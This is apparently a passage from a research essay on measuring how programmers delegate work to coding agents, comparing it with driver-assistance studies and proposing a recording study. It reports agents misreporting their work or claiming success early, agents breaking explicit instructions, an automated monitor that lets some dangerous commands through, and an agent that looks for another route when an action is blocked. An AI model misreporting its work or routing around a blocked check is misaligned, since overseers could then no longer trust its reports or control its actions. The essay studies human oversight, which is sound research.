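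People can also change the count of tasks without changing the work. If the programmer splits ten of the delegated tasks into three requests each, the share rises from 60% to 71% (50 of 70). *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests, or proposed changes to code, written by GitHub's coding agent. In the 20 that were read closely, developers often assigned the same issue to the agent several times to explore different solutions, so counting pull requests would count that issue several times.

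Hours are also difficult to use as a measure, because one person can run several agents at once. If an average of 2.5 agents are working during the 12 active hours, they put in 30 agent-hours. Eight agents would put in 96, which is 240% of the working week and so can't be a share of it. Agents can also work overnight, when the programmer isn't working. A person who can follow only one agent at a time can watch at most an eighth of what eight agents do, so the supervised share of agent time may fall even if the person never looks away.

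Delegation can also be measured as a share of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), so they delegated about 30% of the planning and 80% of the execution. Drivers divide the task in a similar way when they choose the route and let the car steer. However, these percentages depend on what the model counts as one decision. The study also left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's activity and presumably the part in which people delegate most.

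### Is automatic approval a form of engagement?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the closest thing to a fleet study of agents. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before changing a file or running a command, but users could set it to approve actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in over 40%.

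The time a driver-assistance system is engaged corresponds more closely to the time a software agent spends working than to the use of automatic approval. A programmer who approves every command has still handed over the writing of the code. Automatic approval changes how people supervise the agent, and may leave the amount of delegated work unchanged. Turning on automatic approval is more like the UN rule change of January 2026, which lets assistance systems start a lane change without separate approval from the driver.

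The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% may reflect which users reach 750 sessions rather than growing trust. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the date of publication had averaged about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share will rise to 40% even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The Volvo S90 trial had the same problem when cautious drivers stopped using Pilot Assist. Anthropic describes the shift as a steady accumulation of trust, but also suggests that some people were replacing a default they disliked. Following the same users over time would separate these explanations.

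### Interruptions and pauses

Interruptions are a better match for driver-initiated disengagements. Anthropic divides sessions into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Automatic approval and interruptions both increased with experience, which fits the two-dimensional view of automation better than a single scale. Anthropic attributes both increases to experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when necessary, whereas new users check each action beforehand.

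The share of turns that users interrupt depends on how long the turns are. If users interrupt at a constant rate per minute, the chance of interrupting a turn rises from 5% to 9% when turns become 84% longer. Turns could plausibly differ that much. In the later study of 400,000 sessions, Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. Those groups differ in knowledge of the task, not in experience with Claude Code, but they show how much turns can vary. Interruptions per hour of agent work would be closer to disengagements per engaged mile.

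People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude would normally carry on afterwards, so these cases resemble a driver nudging the wheel while lane centring stays on. Only about 14% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, which is closer to a driver taking over.

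Many corrections also come after the agent has stopped, whereas a driver cannot have the car redo a bend it has already taken. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite an analysis by Baumann and others in which users interrupted agents in 5% of interactions but pushed back against the output in 41% of turns. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of these objections. In the GitHub study, too, people intervened by commenting on the pull request, after which the agent started a new run.

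Pauses by the agent are the weakest match of the three. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses, it offered a choice between approaches, which is like asking a passenger which route to take. The 12% in which it lacked a password or other access are closer to a takeover request, because it could not continue without help. Even then, a late answer from the user need not cause harm, whereas a driver has only seconds to take over.

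An agent that pauses more often is not necessarily safer, since it may ask needless questions and still proceed when it should have stopped. All the models in *DelegationBench* (2026) stopped to ask less often when they were acting with tools than when they were only judging whether an action should go ahead. A record of real pauses is therefore better evidence than a model's answers about when it would pause.

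Both sets of reasons come from Claude's own classification of sessions, and Anthropic sells the product, so they call for the same caution as carmakers' fleet data.

### When automatic approval became the default

Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to act to stop the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode". This also changed what automatic approval means, because in auto mode a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

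The automatic approval rate used to include only people who chose to give up the prompts. Now that automatic approval is the default, the rate also includes everyone who leaves the setting unchanged. In a hypothetical group where 40% had chosen automatic approval, the rate would rise to 94% if 90% of the others accepted the new default, even if nobody trusted the agent more. The Volvo update that kept lane centring on in more places also made it unclear how much use reflected drivers' choices, as did the Audis and Volvos in Washington that switched on steering assistance by themselves.

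Switching back to manual approval is more informative under the new default because it takes some effort. Keeping auto mode doesn't necessarily show trust in the agent, since some users won't have noticed the change. Users who had already set their own default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in at first. Comparing how approval changed across plans over the same weeks would give a rough estimate of the default's effect, though the plans attract different users.

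The old and new forms of automatic approval also differ in what they let through. Skipping permissions removes the check, while auto mode replaces the user's check with an automated one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands, but not file reads or edits inside the project. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. The system initiates this handover, which is closer to a takeover request than most of Claude's questions are. Combining both forms in a single rate would be like pooling cars that monitor the driver with cars that don't.

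Even the earlier sessions did not divide cleanly into manual and automatic. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A session could therefore count as manual even though the user had approved the most powerful commands in advance.

### Permission prompts as attention reminders

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic suggests that many people approve commands by reflex, but the 97% alone doesn't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Clicking "approve", like nudging a Tesla's steering wheel, shows little more than that someone was there.

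Anthropic got better evidence by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through, replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the other 110 would have got past both.

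Researchers could never plant such hazards in traffic, so agents are easier to study than cars in this way. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the 13.6% probably understates how many dangerous commands people would catch at work. The figure also doesn't apply to careful reviewers. In its earlier engineering account, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better solution, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

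Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. How users choose a mode affects this comparison, just as driving comparisons are affected when drivers switch on assistance on easy roads. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm whichever method is safer.

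### Attention when the work can wait

Time spent looking away is a poor measure of how well someone supervises a software agent, except when the agent is doing something that can't be reversed. A programmer can watch videos while the agent works and then read every line it wrote, whereas a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds can't go back to see what was on the road. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording the whole sequence of delegating, inspecting and taking back control. It argues that someone who delegates a lot and recovers in time may supervise better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing.

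People can look at an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent while researchers recorded their gaze, heart activity and computer use. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Gaze tracking would register all of this as attention, so to judge supervision, researchers have to record whether a person did anything that could have revealed the fault.

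For everyday use, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews. Attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. It may also be fading if people disagree with the agent less over time or miss planted errors. The researchers acknowledge that employers could use such data for surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a window open to meet a minimum review time.

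Mitchell and colleagues draw on human-factors research on automation to make their larger argument, that supervising agents erodes people's ability to supervise them. In 1983, Bainbridge described the "irony" that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that skills will decline at the rate they fear. The driving recordings only partly support their argument. Warnings became more frequent over several weeks, but in Utah phone use rose by about as much without automation. Neither body of work has followed the same people long enough to measure a loss of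 skill.

Research on agents includes a direct comparison of reported and recorded use, which the driving surveys lack. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people rated how much they delegated on a five-level scale before and after a session, and two researchers rated the recorded session on the same scale.

### Near-misses that may take months to appear

Tang and colleagues have come closest to recording near-misses the way driving studies do. They used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns that led the developer to object or correct the agent. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Agents most often broke an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), and in 23% they misreported their own work, for example by claiming success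 too early. About 90% of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

Like MIT's sample of Autopilot disengagements, this sample includes an episode only if the person reacted. The silent defects that Dissanayake's participants missed would not appear in it, and neither would code that a developer deleted or rewrote without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases because they can't be seen in chat logs. Their count is useful for studying how people correct agents, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of dangerous errors.

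Severity is also harder to rate for software agents than for driving. Time-to-collision and hard braking are imperfect measures, but everyone can calculate them the same way. When two researchers rated the severity of damage in 100 of these episodes, they agreed on 71%, and the AI model matched their final ratings on only 64%.

Whether an error counts as harm may depend on a detail that the log doesn't contain. In an example from *DelegationBench*, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving an image to the bin is reasonable because the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently isn't reasonable unless there is a backup elsewhere.

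Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface as irreversible, but even a small share of actions can affect many sessions. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. If the 0.8% applied there, which it may not, sessions would average one irreversible action in every three. Researchers therefore need to report irreversible actions per session or per task as well as per action.

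Some harm also appears long after the recording ends. An agent might write code that passes every test but exposes customers' passwords, and people might not notice for six months. The session would look like a success because nobody interrupted or complained. A near-crash is over within seconds, so a video clip can contain all of it. For agents, researchers would have to track whether people kept the work, reversed it or later traced a fault to it. Baumann and others found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version, but the rest wasn't necessarily faulty, because people also throw away code that works.

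## Design of a recording study of work delegated to software agents

Researchers have recorded the screens of people working with coding agents, tracked their gaze and collected thousands of session logs. None of the studies cited here combines these methods to follow the same people through months of ordinary work, as MIT followed Tesla owners through months of driving. The study proposed below would do this with programmers, because the tools for recording them are the most developed. Published studies have tried most of its parts, but nobody has run the whole study.

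### METR's labelled screen recordings

In the closest existing study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on their own projects. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed, but they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

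That result applies to the tools of early 2025, but the method is still useful. Developers recorded their screens, and METR paid people who could program and were familiar with the agent to label 143 hours of video. They labeled it at a resolution of about 10 seconds, using 27 categories plus "unknown" for unclear moments, and METR checked one submission in ten. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

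METR discarded 41% of the labelled hours because a developer had broken the rules, the recording was faulty, or its length didn't match the time the developer reported. Labellers also started with the shortest recordings, and developers often didn't record small changes. The percentages therefore describe the labelled recordings that METR kept, not all of the developers' work.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI seemed to save time, but the confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour. A participant in the original trial had held back tasks that felt important or daunting, according to his post *I was one of the developers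 in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

Developers who did other work while an agent was running also struggled to report how long a task took. Researchers can instead estimate the time from session logs. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and counted a person as active in any ten-minute window in which they typed a message. It counted each window only once, even if several sessions were running, to avoid double counting. This method misses anyone who spends half an hour reading code without typing to the agent.

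### Observed sessions, eye tracking and logs

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues with the Cursor agent, in sessions of about an hour. Two researchers independently labelled the same segments, and Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for the developers' actions and 0.89 for their exchanges with the agent. This shows that coders can agree on what someone is doing, although the researchers compared labels for only one session. They told participants to try to use the agent for everything, so the study can't show how much the developers would have chosen to delegate.

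Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten developers using GitHub Copilot for up to two and a quarter hours. They labelled 14 lasting activities, such as reading code, separately from nine momentary events, such as rejecting a change. Two coders labelled the same 20% of the video and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa). They also asked participants to explain the code they had submitted. One participant, whose code had passed 112 of 136 tests, admitted to not understanding the solution at all, which a log of successful tests would not show.

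Developers may work differently when they are watched and asked to think aloud. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers this way for 45 minutes as they worked on their own tasks. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) used a similar method and acknowledges that it may have affected how people worked. Short sessions can also miss much of the supervision. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents in real time and talked most about reviewing the work afterwards.

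Longer recordings are feasible if they are less demanding for participants. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports on a study of 18 developers over five days of their own work. The study logged whether they accepted, dismissed or ignored each of 229 offers of help from an AI assistant.

Eye tracking works in the laboratory but has not proved a good measure of supervision. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) used a tracker that could show which line of code each of its 37 participants was looking at. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' eyes paused less often in tasks where they found a silent defect than in those where they missed one (147 against 167 pauses a minute). But the eyes of the 16 people who found one defect and missed another paused more often in the task where they found it. Time was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for defects found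 and 5.8 for those missed.

Session logs can cover far more work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Developers install a tool that logs their sessions with any of eight agents and records which lines of the saved code came from the agent and which from the person. In the current release, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the saved version, compared with 44% in an earlier release. The sample consists of early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and the logs don't show what the developers were doing while the agent worked.

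### Proposal: participants, duration and baseline

The study would recruit 122 people who write code for a living and have access to an agent, whether or not they use it. If a fifth dropped out, 97 would remain. Researchers would invite people at random from the staff lists of several companies and the contributor lists of active open-source projects. They would not recruit from forums about AI, where enthusiasts gather. They would ask people who declined the invitation how often they use agents. Every participant would receive the same weekly fee, however much they delegated.

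Recording would last twelve weeks. The baseline would be ordinary work with agents, recorded only through logs. A baseline without agents, like euroFOT's three months without cruise control, would not work, because METR's follow-up suggests that the people who delegate most would refuse to take part. Screen capture would begin after two, three or four weeks, chosen at random for each person. If delegation changed when capture began, the staggered start would help separate the effect of screen capture from that of a new model or a deadline.

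Participants could also donate any agent logs from the four weeks before they heard of the study, for comparison with the logs recorded during it. Driving researchers had no such record of behaviour before recording began. Participants could delete embarrassing sessions before donating their logs, but the comparison would still be useful.

This baseline can show whether recording changes people's behaviour. It can't show whether agents make them faster, which would need a trial like METR's.

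### Proposal: what to record

The main measure would be

**share of working time delegated = working minutes with at least one agent active ÷ all working minutes**

The study would count several agents running at once as one and report agents' overnight work separately. It would count a minute as working time if the person had used the keyboard or mouse in a work program within the previous five minutes. The five-minute allowance matters because careful checking can look like inactivity. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they found the silent defect and 43% in tasks where they missed it.

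| Source of data | What it would add | Where it has worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Requests, approvals, stops and model version | Baumann and colleagues | Products use different formats |
| Screen capture | Checking, testing and manual edits | Becker and colleagues | Captures confidential material |
| Active window | Time in each program | Qiao and colleagues, from video | An open window may go unread |
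| Gaze (optional) | Whether a person looked at a file | Dissanayake and colleagues, in a laboratory | Looking is not understanding |
| Later changes | Whether the work lasts | Baumann and colleagues, up to the saved version | The reason may be unclear |

*Evolving with AI* (2026) used anonymised logs from JetBrains editors that included switches to other programs, so researchers can record which window is active without video. To combine data from different products, they would convert each agent's log into the same list of events and check the conversion against screen recordings.

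In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that uses a webcam to estimate which code a person is looking at, without saving the video. They have not yet evaluated how accurately it identifies single lines during natural reading. The study could have about 25 volunteers use it, but only to detect whether they looked at a file at all.

Logs would cover the whole period, while reviewers would label twelve random 15-minute clips per person. For 97 people, that is 291 hours, about twice what METR labelled. The clips would come from all working time after capture began, whether or not an agent was running. Choosing only moments when people stepped in would miss the problems that nobody noticed, as MIT's test of Autopilot users did.

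In the last two weeks, participants would explain two randomly chosen changes that an agent had made for them, and researchers would grade the answers against the code. The questions would wait until then because asking earlier might make people read more carefully. Participants would also estimate how much of their time they had delegated, for comparison with the logs. Such estimates may be inaccurate. In METR's (2026) survey about AI's effect on the value of people's work, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and measured productivity.

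### Proposal: the event scheme

| Event | When coders mark it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of delegation | A person gives an agent a new task | Agent log |
| Approval | A person permits an action or accepts a plan | Agent log |
| Intervention | A person stops, rejects or corrects the work, during or after it | Agent log and screen |
| Agent-initiated stop | The agent stops before finishing, to ask something or because it can't continue | Agent log |
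| Return to manual work | A person continues the delegated task by hand | Screen |
| Later reversal | Someone removes or rewrites work that the person had accepted | Code history after 30 and 90 days |

The study would not count a follow-up request on the same task as a new delegation. Tang and colleagues report that developers in 11,579 code-editor sessions rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went. If the study counted every message, the people who hesitated most would appear to delegate the most. The study would also not count automatic approvals as approvals, because nobody made a decision, but it would record that the automatic approval setting was on.

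Annotators would mark whether each intervention came during the agent's work or after it, because users object to the output far more often than they interrupt the agent (45.7% versus 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat).

The study would need to compare reversals of agent-written code with reversals of code that the same person wrote by hand, since programmers replace plenty of their own work too. Annotators would also record the reason for each reversal, such as a fault or a change of plan. Survival alone is weak evidence of quality. More agent-written code survived in sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything (65.0%), but Baumann and colleagues point out that users may simply have checked less.

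### Proposal: two coders label one session

In this invented session, a programmer asks an agent to fix a date error in an invoicing program. Coders label each minute "agent" if the agent is working, "directing" if the agent is idle while the person instructs it or checks its work, or "manual" if the person is working by hand.

| Minute | What the recording contains | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
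| 1 | Programmer reads the code | Manual | Manual |
| 2 | Programmer writes and sends a request | Directing; start of delegation | Directing; start of delegation |
| 3 | Agent searches the files | Agent | Agent |
| 4 | Programmer lets the agent run tests | Agent; approval | Agent; approval |
| 5 | Agent edits while the programmer reads email | Agent | Agent |
| 6 | Agent continues editing | Agent | Agent |
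| 7 | Agent stops to ask which time zone to use | Agent; agent-initiated stop | Agent; agent-initiated stop |
| 8 | Programmer writes an answer | Directing | Directing |
| 9 | Agent edits the wrong file and the programmer stops it | Agent; intervention | Agent; intervention |
| 10 | Programmer writes a correction | Directing | Directing |
| 11 | Agent finishes the fix | Agent | Agent |
| 12 | Programmer reads the changes | Directing | Directing |
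| 13 | Programmer continues reading | Directing | Directing |
| 14 | Programmer rewrites one line in 20 seconds, then rereads it | Manual; return to manual work | Directing; intervention |
| 15 | Programmer runs the tests and saves the code | Manual | Directing |

The coders disagree about the last two minutes of the recording. Coder A argues that the programmer had taken the task back, because the agent did nothing more. Coder B considers the programmer's edit a small correction made while checking.

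They replay the clip and find that the rule, "continues the delegated task by hand", fits both views. They agree to mark a return to manual work only after at least a minute of manual editing, so coder B's labels stand. If they couldn't agree, a third coder would decide. They add the new rule to the coding manual and recheck earlier clips for similar cases. The one-minute limit is arbitrary, so the researchers also report the results with limits of 30 seconds and two minutes.

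Agreement statistics would use the labels assigned before discussion, because discussion makes any two coders agree. The coders gave the same state to 13 of the 15 minutes (87%), and Cohen's kappa is 0.78. Both coders labeled the agent as working for 7 minutes (47%), so their disagreement doesn't change the main measure. But the share of manual work is 20% by coder A's labels and 7% by coder B's.

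If a colleague replaced the fix after six weeks because it failed for customers abroad, coders would also record a later reversal, even though nothing in the 15 minutes would have revealed the fault.

### Proposal: how many people

The number of people needed follows from how much their shares differ and how precise the average has to be:

**n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²**

where s is the standard deviation between people and d is the margin on each side of the average. With a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a margin of 5, n is 96.04, so the study needs 97 people.

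As with drivers, recording each person for longer can't reduce the number of people needed below 97, but recording them too briefly would raise it. With weekly swings of 15 points, the study would need 131 people recorded for one week each, or 99 recorded for twelve weeks each. Comparisons between groups would be less precise, since splitting 97 people evenly between two products would give a margin of error of about 10 points on the difference.

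The 25-point spread is an assumption, and the real spread could be wider. In SWE-chat, the agent wrote virtually all the saved code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. If the remaining sessions count as half agent-written, the standard deviation between sessions is about 40 points. People should differ less than single sessions do, but if they differed as much, the study would need 246 people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey designed to estimate how much the autonomy developers grant varies between people and between activities. If autonomy depends mostly on the activity, people with similar jobs will have similar averages and the study will need fewer participants. Researchers could start with 20 people, measure the spread and adjust the target as more joined.

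### Employer secrets

Pooling the results, as L3Pilot did for carmakers, would protect employers in the published findings, but the recordings would need separate protection because they could show unreleased products or passwords.

In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), some companies kept ownership of the recordings and gave researchers access, while one participant allowed only audio recording. Kumar and colleagues avoided proprietary code by using open-source projects, which is simpler but leaves out most commercial work.

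The proposed study would keep recordings on the employer's computers, where coders would label them, and only event times and totals would leave those computers. Participants could pause the recording, but the software would log how long each pause lasted. If people paused mostly while an agent was running, the researchers would know that the recordings were biased.

### Bystanders' data

MIT put labels on car windows to warn passengers about the recording, and Virginia Tech let only the consenting participant drive. Neither measure would protect a colleague whose message appears on a participant's screen, or a customer whose address is in a test file.

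Screen capture would cover only the editor, the terminal and the agent. For email, chat and video calls, the software would record the type of program and the time spent in it, but no content. Participants may paste customers' details into requests to the agent, so software would have to remove names and addresses from the logs before annotators read them. The software would miss some of these details, which is one reason to keep the data with the employer.

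### Changed behaviour under recording

Driving researchers used small cameras, recorded for weeks and relied on people getting used to them. The same approach would probably work in part for studying work delegated to software agents. Becker and colleagues write that the developers in their study broadly reported that recording and other changes to their routine had little effect. But those developers were working on open-source projects, whereas an employee may fear that the boss will see how little they check the agent's work. That fear may last longer than drivers' awareness of cameras, which supposedly fades after an hour.

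Employers would therefore have to agree in writing not to view any individual's results or clips, even though they would store the files. An outside administrator would control access. Researchers could use the donated logs and the staggered start of screen capture to tell whether people delegated less once they were being watched, but not whether they checked the work more carefully, because there would be no earlier video for comparison.

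### Model updates during the study

Researchers on the Volvo trial couldn't isolate the effect of a software update, because no driver used both versions and no car stayed on the old one. A short study of agents can avoid this problem by fixing the version, as Qiao and colleagues did when they had everyone use Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixing the version for twelve weeks would force people to use an outdated tool, so the study would no longer record their ordinary work.

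The study would let the agents update as usual and log the model, product version and approval setting in every session. Participants would start in different weeks, so an update would reach some early in their recording and others late. Researchers could then compare the same people before and after the update, alongside users of products that hadn't changed.

Use can also change quickly for other reasons. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, although this may partly reflect new users. A steady rise of 30 points over seven months would amount to about 12 points in twelve weeks, more than twice the study's margin of error. The study would therefore need to report results by calendar month and list the models in use at the time.
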